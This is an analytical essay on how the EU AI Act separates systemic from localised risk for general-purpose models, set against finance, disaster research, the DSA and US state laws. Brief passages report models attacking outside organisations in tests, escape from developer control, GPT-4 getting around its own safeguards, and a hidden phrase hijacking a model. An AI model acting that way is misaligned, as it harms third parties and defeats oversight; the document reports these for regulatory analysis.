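# Localised and systemic risk in the EU's rules for general-purpose AI: where the boundary lies and why it is hard to draw

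## What depends on whether a risk is called systemic?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it covers finished products and their uses, such as a program that ranks job applicants, a camera that recognises faces or a chatbot on a shop's website. Chapter V covers the large AI models on which firms build such products. A company that releases one of these models has fairly few duties, mostly about paperwork and copyright. If the model carries "systemic risk", the company must also test it for dangerous behaviour, work out how it could cause large-scale harm, report serious incidents and guard it against theft.

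### Models, systems and the value chain

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that can competently perform many distinct tasks and that firms can build into many products. The model must display "significant generality", according to the wording in SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, part of an unofficial copy of the law. That wording covers the model however its maker brings it to market, whether as a free download or as a service that customers rent over the internet.

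Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, has offered a rule of thumb for which models count as general-purpose. According to *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, PubAffairs Bruxelles' repost of the Commission's announcement, a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and can generate language. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and the total used to train a model is its training compute. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that go with systemic risk only when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the first threshold.

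An AI model is, roughly, a very large file of numbers that turns an input into an output. It is of little use to a customer until someone adds at least a way to type a question and read the answer. Recital 97 of the Act, which the European Commission follows in its guidance to companies, gives a user interface as an example of an added component. The model and these components together make an AI system. ChatGPT is a system, and it runs on models that OpenAI also rents out to other firms. The Commission treats a model as the same model throughout the stages of its development.

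Several firms may stand between a model and the person it affects. For example, a company in Paris might train a model and sell access to it. A software house in Kraków uses that access to build a tool that summarises medical letters, and a hospital in Lisbon buys the tool for its doctors. The Paris company is the model provider. The software house is a downstream provider, meaning that its AI system contains someone else's model, and the hospital is a deployer. The whole sequence, down to the doctor who reads the summary, is called the value chain. The software house probably cannot inspect the model, let alone retrain it, and the hospital knows even less about it. Both therefore rely heavily on what the Paris company finds out about the model and passes on.

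### Two schemes that do not line up

The Act classifies AI systems by how they are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work or in schools. The next level, high risk, includes software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery. For limited-risk systems, such as ordinary chatbots, the main requirement is that people are told they are dealing with AI. The lowest level covers everything else.

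This scheme gives little weight to what the technology could do if others used it differently. A simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk, while a recipe website that runs on the most capable model in the world is not. Even the newest bans work this way. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, but William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) stresses that capability alone does not trigger the ban. The maker must either intend that output, or offer a system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces it and lacks adequate safeguards.

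That approach does not work for general-purpose models, because nobody can list their uses in advance. The Act instead sorts them into two classes, those with systemic risk ("systemic-risk models" for short) and those without. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities and to a significant impact on the EU market.

The "high-risk" label applies to AI systems and the "systemic risk" label to general-purpose models, so "high-risk" is not a lower grade of "systemic". The two labels usually bind different companies. A bank can run a high-risk credit system on a small, ordinary model, and a systemic-risk model can be used in a game that is not high-risk. If a hospital's diagnostic tool is high-risk and runs on a systemic-risk model, the high-risk rules apply to the tool's maker and the systemic-risk rules to the model's maker.

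### What model providers owe

Article 53 sets out the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. It must tell firms that build on the model about the model's capabilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used to train the model.

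Article 55 adds duties for providers of systemic-risk models. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), they must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the physical infrastructure it sits on. Evaluation includes adversarial testing, which means organised attempts to find weaknesses and provoke misuse. At an earlier stage, a provider must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

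Open-source models get a partial exemption. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), drawing on the Commission's guidance, explains that an open licence can free a provider from some of the documentation duties if the model meets certain conditions. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a training summary, and a systemic-risk model gets no exemption. Being classified as systemic-risk therefore adds more duties for an open-source provider than for others, because it brings the new duties and restores the waived ones.

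| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary open-source model | Systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | Exempt, on conditions | Yes |
| Information for downstream providers | Yes | Exempt, on conditions | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, with adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
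| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for model and infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

Providers have some choice in how they prove that they comply. Many follow the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* points out that Article 53(4) also lets them use another method if they can show the Commission that it is adequate.

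### One word, two jobs

The rules use the word "systemic" to classify both models and risks. If a model is classed as having systemic risk, its provider takes on all the obligations in the lower half of the table. The provider must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, but can leave other risks out of that work.

If a systemic-risk model gives poor advice on the tenancy law of one small country and a few tenants lose their deposits, Article 55 does not oblige the provider to study that problem, although the provider must study whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. When an ordinary model has a flaw that thousands of products inherit, its provider must document the model but need not assess systemic risks unless the model is classified as a systemic-risk model. Whether a risk is systemic therefore affects a provider's duties only if its model is in that class, and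 a careful reading of the risk cannot correct a mistake in classifying the model.

The size of the harm and the kind of model involved are easy to confuse, because the European Commission's short explanation of systemic risk combines them. In a set of questions and answers, the Commission describes systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced" models. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A threat to fundamental rights can be as small as one unfair refusal of a loan, so these examples don't settle how large a harm must be to count as systemic.

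The Act has no name for risks that are not systemic. "Localised risk" is a working term, with no legal force, for a risk whose harm stays with one user, organisation, place or deployment. That harm can still be severe. A patient's death after a faulty diagnosis, for example, may be localised. The law also addresses localised risks, since the bans and the high-risk rules exist largely to protect individuals from mistreatment by AI systems.

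### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

However, the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act to delay the high-risk rules. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit, education, biometrics, policing and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

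Model providers got no such delay. Legal 500 lists their Chapter V duties among the obligations that already apply. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) dates the start of the Commission's powers over them to 2 August 2026, as the Commission had announced. The main changes that Legal 500 and William Fry describe are new dates, new bans and a grace period for marking AI-generated content. These concern AI systems, not the two classes of model or the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Smaller amendments to the chapter are possible, but its substance seems unchanged. For now, someone whom a hiring tool rejects unfairly cannot rely on the Act's high-risk rules and must look to older law, such as discrimination or data protection law, even though the provider of the underlying model already has duties under the Act.

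### Enforcement so far

Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Until 2 August 2026, the Commission could question providers informally but had no power to punish them. It can now do so, and it can also demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Since 10 August 2026, a further regulation, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, has governed how the Commission conducts model evaluations and fine proceedings. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

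The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The maximum is the same for models with and without systemic risk, but providers of models with systemic risk have more duties that they can be fined for breaching.

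The AI Office has described "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice, but it turned to formal requests for information within weeks. Sources differ on the date. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, gives 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while a legal commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, but The Star's report of this, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), doesn't give the date they were sent. It does mention a post on the subject by Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, from the previous weekend (29 and 30 August), which may explain the later date. The 24th seems likelier because Mätzler writes from the providers' side and quotes the title of the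 requests, but his is the only account that supports it.

The requests differed between the two classes. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. According to Nemko Digital, the safety questions covered how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. According to Mondaq, a separate set went to companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Accounts differ on whether the figure of 30 covers both sets or only the copyright set.

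In October, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients of the requests, along with several unnamed Chinese firms, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both American companies had admitted that their models attacked outside organisations during tests. A request is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the Commission was still reviewing the replies at the time. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning the same two companies about safety incidents.

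### One wrong answer, or one fault in every product

If a chatbot gives a woman a wrong answer about whether she can take two medicines together and she falls ill, the harm may be grave, but it is limited to her, and the next person to ask may well get a correct answer. A fault in the model itself can affect many products at once. For example, a certain phrase hidden in a document might make the model obey the document's author. If a pharmacy's app, a bank's help desk and a town hall's form checker all run on that model, all three have the fault at the same time. Each can try to work around it, but only the model provider can fix it at the source. Whether Article 55 required the provider to look for such a fault beforehand still depends on whether the model is classed as having systemic risk, and the number of products that share the fault does not settle that by itself.

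## How do other fields and laws tell systemic risk from local risk?

The word "systemic" came to the AI Act from elsewhere and has its longest history in banking. Disaster researchers, EU lawmakers in their law on online platforms, and two American states have also tried to separate harm that stays local from harm that does not. Their answers differ because they start from different worries: that a system people rely on may stop working, that damage may spread in ways nobody can trace, that a service may reach a large part of the population, or that a great many people may die at once.

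### Finance and the breakdown of a system

When a bank in a small town makes bad loans and closes, its owners lose money and its customers have to go elsewhere, but other banks carry on. Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, define systemic risk as "the risk or probability of breakdowns in an entire system", rather than in single parts. They see it in most or all of the parts moving together. In banking, this would mean many banks failing at about the same time, in one country or in several.

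The economist Kaufman and the law professor Scott found that people used the term "systemic risk" in three ways. The broadest use covers one large shock that hits most of the economy almost at once, and leaves open how the damage reaches each bank.

In a narrower sense, systemic risk means the risk of a cascade, where harm spreads because one failure causes others. For example, Bank A cannot repay Bank B, which then cannot repay Bank C. The chain continues only while each bank's loss is larger than its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. If Bank B loses the €50 million it lent to Bank A but has €80 million in capital, it survives in a weaker state and Bank C is safe.

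In the remaining use, banks with the same exposure get into trouble together, even if they owe each other nothing. Suppose a bank fails because of its loans to hotel builders. Investors who don't know which other banks made similar loans may pull their money out of all the other banks until they find out. This is close to what engineers would call a correlated failure, in which many parties fail at once because they depend on the same component.

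Failures can be correlated without being more frequent on average. If a hundred hospitals each have their own booking software, and each program fails on one day in a hundred, an average of one hospital has an outage each day. If they all share one program with the same failure rate, all hundred have an outage on one day in a hundred, and none do on the other 99. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025), the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU financial law in force since January 2023, treats concentration in outside suppliers, such as cloud services, as a common source of systemic cyber risk.

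Kaufman and Scott found little evidence of cascades in American banking, although cascades are the more famous danger. When Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had lent to it or held deposits there. A government agency protected all the creditors, so no bank lost money. Congressional staff calculated that, without that protection, no banks would have become insolvent at a loss of ten cents on the dollar, and 27 would have at 60 cents, more than ten times the actual loss from the failure.

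A simulation by Craig Furfine, based on debts between American banks in early 1998, gave a similar result. If the largest borrower had failed and its lenders had lost 40 per cent of what it owed them, two to six other banks would also have failed, together holding less than 1 per cent of all bank assets. In real crises, trouble spread almost only to banks that had similar investments and faced the same shock, which suggests that correlated failure is the more common route. However, this evidence is older than the 2008 crisis, and the simulation covers only direct debts. It leaves out what happens when many banks have to sell the same assets at the same time and drive down the price.

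The word "breakdown" is a weak point in the definition. *What is systemic risk anyway* (2009), from the Atlanta Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, objects that another definition then in use would cover an earthquake, a sharp rise in the oil price or a coup. It finds even Kaufman and Scott's wording imprecise. A separate Atlanta Fed article calls their definition probably the best so far, but doubts whether anyone could say if the run on Northern Rock, a British bank, put the financial system at risk of breakdown.

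Uncertainty about what counts as systemic risk can be expensive. Taylor argues in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* that a clear, measurable definition would limit government bailouts, because a firm whose failure didn't meet it could not claim a rescue on the grounds of systemic risk.

The EU defines systemic risk in finance in Article 2(c) of Regulation 1092/2010, which set up the European Systemic Risk Board. In the 2010 wording, which Hacker and colleagues quote, it is a risk of "disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. Disruption is a lower bar than breakdown, but disruption that could harm only the financial sector does not qualify. The article adds that all kinds of financial firms and markets may be systemically important "to some degree", which makes systemic importance a matter of degree, and it does not say where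 the line falls.

### How supervisors score a bank

To decide each year which banks pose a systemic risk, the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, scores the world's largest banks. According to its *Global systemically important banks*, the score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is. A cautious bank can therefore score higher than a reckless one if its failure would do more damage.

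The score has five categories, each worth 20 per cent: size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness, substitutability and complexity. Substitutability concerns services that customers could not easily get elsewhere if the bank failed, and despite the name, a bank scores higher the harder it is to replace. Most categories contain several indicators. For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for all banks in the sample and multiply by 10,000:

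indicator score = 10,000 × (bank's amount ÷ total for the sample)

A bank with 3 per cent of the total therefore gets 300 points. Supervisors average the indicators within each category, with some differences in weight, and then average the five categories. A bank that scores at least 130 joins the list of global systemically important banks and must hold extra capital. In exceptional cases, supervisors can also add a bank that scores below 130.

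Two American banks of almost the same size illustrate what the method detects. *Systemic Importance Indicators for 33 U.S. Bank Holding Companies* (Allahrakha, Glasserman and Young, 2015) lists total exposures, the method's measure of size, of $410 billion for Bank of New York Mellon (BNY Mellon) and $425 billion for PNC at the end of 2013. PNC is mainly an ordinary lender, while BNY Mellon is a custody bank, which keeps shares and bonds safe for pension funds and other investors and handles the related payments. The category scores below are calculated from the two banks' figures and the sample totals in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, converted at about $1.38 to the euro.

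| Category | BNY Mellon | PNC |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 45 | 46 |
| Cross-border activity | 62 | 2 |
| Interconnectedness | 109 | 25 |
| Substitutability | 790, cut to 500 | 12 |
| Complexity | 33 | 65 |
| Average of the five | 150 | 30 |

These averages match the overall scores of 1.50 and 0.30 per cent that Allahrakha and colleagues report. BNY Mellon had less than half a per cent of the sample's total exposures but about 17 per cent of the assets in custody and 6.5 per cent of the payments. If BNY Mellon had had PNC's substitutability score, its average would have been about 52, far below the threshold. Wells Fargo, nearly five times as large as BNY Mellon, scored only slightly higher, at 172.

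BNY Mellon is still on the list, in the lowest group, with an extra capital requirement of 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets (Portfolio, *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát*, 2026). State Street, another custody bank, is in the same group. PNC is not among the 29 banks. *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026) reports that JPMorgan alone faces the highest requirement, 2.5 per cent.

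Custody banks dispute the method. In a letter to the Basel Committee, State Street (2017) pointed out that the assets in custody belong to the clients. The bank keeps them separate from its own property and cannot use them to pay its debts, so a large total does not mean a large loss if the bank fails. State Street also complained that some assets are counted twice, because a global custodian and its local partner both report the same share certificate. State Street stood to save money if the Committee agreed, but its points about the size of a possible loss are reasonable. They do less to address the worry about substitutability, which is that thousands of pension funds might be unable to trade or access their investments while they look for another custodian.

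The Committee had partly accepted the complaint in 2013, when it limited the substitutability score to 500 points. It later proposed removing the limit, which State Street opposed in its letter. The limit is still in place, so a bank that has reached it can take on more custody business without raising its score. According to *JPM stands alone as substitutability cap reins in G-Sib score*, five American banks, including BNY Mellon and State Street, had reached the limit in the latest assessment.

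Measuring danger differently can also change how banks rank. Allahrakha and colleagues describe a contagion index that multiplies a bank's size by its leverage (how much it relies on borrowed money) and by the share of its debts owed to other financial firms. The index is meant to measure how much of a bank's losses would pass on to the rest of the banking system. BNY Mellon and State Street had high leverage and owed much of their debt to other financial firms, but neither was among the five banks that scored particularly high on the full index. A supervisor concerned about losses spreading between banks might therefore worry less about custody banks than one concerned about losing the services they provide.

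Banks can also change their behaviour in response to the measure. According to the compliance news site GRIP, the Basel Committee proposed changes in March 2024 to stop some banks from "window dressing", which means making their figures look better for the reporting date.

The score treats the global economy as the system, but a bank too small to threaten the global economy can still severely damage the economy of one country. The Basel Committee has separate principles for such banks, under which national authorities assess how a failure would affect the domestic economy. The same failure can therefore be systemic within one country but local on a global scale. In the AI Act, the corresponding system is the EU market.

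### Disasters and the four features of Ortwin Renn

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) extended the idea of systemic risk beyond banking in its 2003 report *Emerging Systemic Risks in the 21st Century*. As quoted by Hacker and colleagues, the report contrasts risks that affect individuals and have only "an isolated impact on society", such as car accidents, with risks to the systems on which society depends. Its examples of such systems are health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. It covers natural disasters, industrial accidents, infectious diseases, terrorism and food safety, and mostly leaves out financial markets.

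The report lists four forces behind these risks: demographic, environmental, technological and socioeconomic change. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) uses air travel to explain the role of technology. Aircraft let doctors and supplies reach a disaster faster, but they also helped COVID-19 spread around the world.

The German risk researcher Ortwin Renn and his colleagues describe four features of systemic risks. Carey explains each one, and a contaminated batch of animal feed illustrates them.

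- **Complexity:** many causes combine, so it is hard to identify them and measure what each contributes. The feed may have gone to hundreds of farms, mixed with other feed, and the animals' age and health may affect how much harm it does.
- **Uncertainty:** even good methods cannot predict exactly when harm will happen or how bad it will be. Scientists may know that the contaminant is dangerous without knowing how many people will fall ill.
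- **Ambiguity:** people can accept the same findings and disagree about what they mean. One expert may consider a trace of the contaminant in milk acceptable, while another wants all the milk destroyed.
- **Ripple effects:** the harm reaches areas far from its source. Shoppers stop buying meat, farmers go bankrupt, and neighbouring countries close their borders to imports.

This approach catches things the bank score would miss, including damage that passes from one sector to another. Its main weakness is that it has no unit of measurement. A regulator could not add complexity and ambiguity together into a score, and would have to decide how much of each feature is enough. Most new technologies are complex and uncertain to some extent, especially in their early years.

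Ambiguity and uncertainty also depend on what people know. A familiar danger can therefore look less systemic than an unfamiliar one that does less damage. A risk may also become less systemic once researchers understand it better, even if the possible harm stays the same. Carey makes a related criticism of the AI Act, arguing that it uses systemic risk as a stand-in for uncertainty about what general-purpose models will do.

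The car accidents are also hard to classify when counted together. One crash is local, but a country's crashes over a year kill many people, fill hospital beds and cost a great deal of money. The OECD's contrast depends on whether an accident disturbs the system around it. Since each crash has its own cause and the roads keep working, even a very large total may not count as systemic.

### Reach under the Digital Services Act

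The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, uses the term systemic risk without defining it. Article 33 first settles who must deal with such risks. The duties fall on platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million active users a month in the EU, which Hacker and colleagues put at about 10 per cent of the population. These companies must then assess four categories of risk under Article 34:

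1. the spread of illegal content;
2. negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of the child;
3. negative effects on civic debate, elections and public security;
4. negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Companies must look for systemic risks if their platforms have enough users, and the list sets out which risks they must look for. Even a technically simple website with 50 million users would therefore fall under these rules, whereas the AI Act's class of systemic-risk models starts from advanced capabilities.

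Some harm on a large platform is still local. Recital 80, part of the law's explanatory introduction, covers illegal content that spreads "rapidly and widely", for example through accounts with very many followers. One forged concert ticket on a large marketplace is a matter for the buyer and perhaps the police. If the marketplace's recommendations keep showing forged tickets to millions of people, the company has a systemic risk to assess. Article 34 also requires companies to consider the design of their recommender systems, the software that decides what each user sees next.

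The DSA comes closest to recognising accumulation, in which many small, separate harms add up to an effect on society. Suppose a video app keeps teenagers awake for an extra half hour each night. One teenager's lost sleep is a problem for the family, but if millions lose sleep for years, exam results and mental health may suffer across a country. The harm does not have to spread from one teenager to another, and it can occur even when the app works as its designers intended.

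Hacker and colleagues propose that systemic risk should involve collective harm that goes beyond the total of the individual harms, such as damage to an institution. On that view, a million people each losing a little money might not be a systemic harm, but a million people slightly doubting that votes are counted honestly could be, because their doubts could weaken an election. The distinction is useful but not very sharp, since enough individual losses will usually have some effect on society.

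A user threshold is much easier to apply than Renn's features, provided companies count honestly. But the duties start abruptly, so a platform with 44 million users escapes those that apply at 45 million. The threshold also works poorly for rare and severe harm, because an attack that ten people plan in a forum with 2,000 members could be just as deadly as one planned on a large platform.

The missing definition also creates a problem by leaving companies room to decide what counts as a systemic risk. The DSA requires their assessments to be proportionate to the risks, and Hacker and colleagues warn that companies can use this as an excuse for a light check. They still conclude that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, chiefly because it does not tie the risk to the most advanced technology. That judgement seems fair for harms that grow with audience size, but it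 is less convincing for help with building a weapon, where a single capable user may be enough to cause the harm.

### Harm thresholds in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines "catastrophic risk" by the amount of harm. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations, will materially contribute to a single incident in which more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost.

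The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 brought the law close to California's, and the two thresholds now appear to be the same, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

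A count of this kind gives companies and regulators a clearer target than "breakdown" or "ambiguity". It also covers single, very large events, which the other approaches handle badly. A geographically local event, such as the release of a poison in a crowded hall, could kill 60 people without setting off a second disaster, affecting a shared service or reaching anyone outside the building.

The figures are arbitrary, as any such figures must be, and there is no deep reason why 51 serious injuries should be a catastrophe and 50 should not. A company must also estimate the numbers before anything has happened, so the test is less precise than it looks. Two careful teams could agree that a model might help a poisoner but disagree about whether 20 or 200 people would be exposed.

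The words "single incident" matter more than the exact figures because they exclude nearly all harm that accumulates across separate events, however great the total. If a model gave slightly wrong medical advice to ten million people over a year and 500 of them died in separate places, the law would probably treat the deaths as 500 incidents. The list of conduct narrows the test further. It excludes a model that stops working and leaves hospitals without a vital service, because the model has not built a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control.

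### Four cases that divide the tests

The disagreements are easiest to see when the tests are applied to the same events. The table compares only the idea of harm behind each test, leaving aside which companies or conduct each law covers. For finance, it uses Kaufman and Scott's definition, extended to other systems such as hospitals.

| Event | Finance | Risk research | DSA | Harm thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
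| Cascade: a large bank fails and brings down six small ones | No | Yes | No | Yes, if losses exceed $1 billion |
| Correlated failure: shared booking software stops for a day in every hospital in a country, with no serious injuries | Probably | In part | No | No |
| Accumulation: a video app with 60 million users in the EU slightly worsens teenagers' sleep | No | Probably | Yes | No |
| One very large event: an explosion at a chemical plant kills 60 people | No | In part | No | Yes |

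The bank failures resemble the worst outcome in Furfine's simulation of a single large failure. One failure does cause others, but the small banks hold so little of the system's money that the rest of the system keeps working. Financial economists would therefore not call the outcome systemic, even though falling dominoes are their usual image of systemic risk. Risk researchers would count the knock-on effects on the towns that lose their banks, and a loss of more than $1 billion would meet a harm threshold whatever happened to the other banks. The DSA's four categories do not cover such failures.

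The hospital case fits Kaufman and Scott's definition because the whole system fails together, provided that a day without bookings counts as a breakdown. The OECD would recognise a threat to a system on which society depends, but a known software fault that engineers repair by the evening has little of the uncertainty or ambiguity that Renn describes. Nobody has died and the cost is modest, so the harm is far below the thresholds. The DSA mentions public health, but its rules concern large online audiences and would not apply to a program that only hospital clerks use.

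The video app clearly falls under the DSA because of its audience and its effect on minors. It also fits Renn's features, since researchers may argue for years about how much of the tiredness the app causes and how much it matters. It would not count as systemic in finance, which requires a breakdown, because the schools stay open and the app works. A harm threshold would not cover it either, since that requires an incident and no one could say which night it happened.

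The explosion gives almost the opposite result. It kills 60 people at once, which passes the American threshold, although the harm may be confined to the factory site while every other chemical plant in the country keeps running. In finance, that would count as the failure of one part. The OECD includes industrial accidents among its subjects, but an explosion with a well-understood cause and few effects elsewhere has little in common with the risks that Renn describes. The DSA does not help classify the explosion, because the plant has no users.

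## What does the AI Act's definition require?

The AI Act does not use any of those four tests unchanged. Its definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), combines advanced capability, wide use, damage to society and the spread of harm along the value chain. The definition is one long sentence with no numbers, and lawyers disagree about how these elements relate to each other.

### The parts of Article 3(65)

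According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a systemic risk has to meet four conditions:

1. It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Under Article 3(64), these are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. It must have "a significant impact on the Union market".
3. That impact must come either from the models' reach, meaning how widely people and firms use them, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm may have happened already or be reasonably foreseeable.
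4. It must be something "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A remote chance of disaster can therefore be as great a risk as a near certainty of moderate harm. Since foreseeable harm counts, a provider must look for risks before the first accident happens. But the Act does not specify how large an impact must be to count as "significant", or how many people or products must be affected for harm to be "at scale".

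### What "specific to" means

In everyday English, a symptom is specific to measles if no other disease causes it. If the definition uses "specific" in this strict sense, a risk is systemic only when the most advanced models cause it and weaker ones do not.

If "specific to" in the definition meant "caused only by", very little would qualify as systemic risk. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) looks at the safety report that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023. The report covered about a dozen kinds of risk, including false answers, bias, disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity and the spread of weapons. Researchers had already found most of them in smaller, earlier models. The new one came from linking GPT-4 to other systems, which let it find risky alternatives to things that its own safeguards blocked. On this strict reading, even help with weapons might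 not qualify, although the Commission gives it as a leading example of systemic risk.

Hacker and colleagues describe a more workable sense, in which a risk is specific to advanced capabilities if those capabilities significantly increase it. Suppose an attack would injure 10,000 people. An older model gives an unskilled attacker a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and the newest model raises that to 1 in 1,000. The average number of injuries per attempt rises from 0.1 to 10. Both models carry the risk, but it is a hundred times greater with the newest one, so it would count as specific to high-impact capabilities.

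As Hacker and colleagues point out, a risk does not count as systemic if it is about the same in weaker models, even if it is high in absolute terms. Suppose an older, weaker model and a new one both get a medicine dose wrong in one answer out of 200. The risk is not specific to the new model, even though ten million questions would produce 50,000 wrong doses.

They also consider a much looser sense, in which a risk could be systemic if it came from an ability that the most advanced models share with weaker ones, such as writing text. False answers and large-scale discrimination could then be systemic risks. They would prefer this result but conclude that the law does not support it, because the Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power, which would make little sense if any competent model had those capabilities. The "increased by" sense also fits the definition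 of risk in Article 3(2) and recital 110, under which systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities. Their conclusion seems right for the law as it stands.

Even so, "increased by" may be broader than it first appears, because capability affects what people let a model do. A company would not let a weak model run its payroll unsupervised, because the mistakes would be obvious within a week. It might hand the job to a very capable model, check it less and less, and discover an error only after months of wrong payments. The capable model may make fewer mistakes per payslip and still cause more harm, because people rely on it more. The Act does not specify whether this kind of increase counts.

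### The Union market

The phrase "Union market" might cover only trade and money. The Act's legal basis supports this reading, since Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty allows common rules for the internal market. So does the Act's origin in product safety law. Hacker and colleagues object that this reading would leave out much of what the law is meant to protect. For example, a model that describes applicants from one ethnic group less favourably violates their right to equal treatment, but any effect on the market might be hard to detect.

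Hacker and colleagues prefer to treat the market as a space created by law, with fundamental rights as part of its structure, so that serious damage to those rights is also damage to the market. They admit that the wording does not settle the matter, because Article 3(65) still seems to require a market impact in addition to the harm. But a purely economic reading makes the list of protected interests almost redundant, since there would be no reason to mention fundamental rights if only their financial side effects counted. They also note that the Digital Services Act has the same legal basis and does not limit systemic risk to market effects.

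The phrase probably also has the simpler function of tying the risk to the EU. If a fault harms only customers in Brazil, it is hard to see an impact on the Union market, however broadly one defines it.

Kutterer describes a possible method for deciding how large the impact must be, taken from an earlier study of Russian disinformation for the Commission. The study judged content by both how dangerous it was and how large an audience it had. Very dangerous content could reach a systemic level with a small audience, while milder content needed a large one. She warns that the method does not transfer directly to AI models, because their answers do not go straight to the public. It still fits Article 3(65), under which an impact can be significant because of either wide use or serious harm.

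### Spreading along the value chain

The last condition is also ambiguous, because the words "that can be propagated" come directly after the list of negative effects and might apply only to those effects, not to an impact that comes from reach. Hacker and colleagues treat propagation as a condition for every systemic risk, but they quote the article with an "and" before these words that is not in the official text. The extra word makes their reading look more certain than it is.

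The difference could matter for a chatbot that 30 million Europeans use directly, if no other firm builds on its model. The model has reach, but its faults cannot spread to downstream firms. If every systemic risk must be able to spread along the value chain, and the chain means a series of firms, the chatbot's faults would not count as systemic risks.

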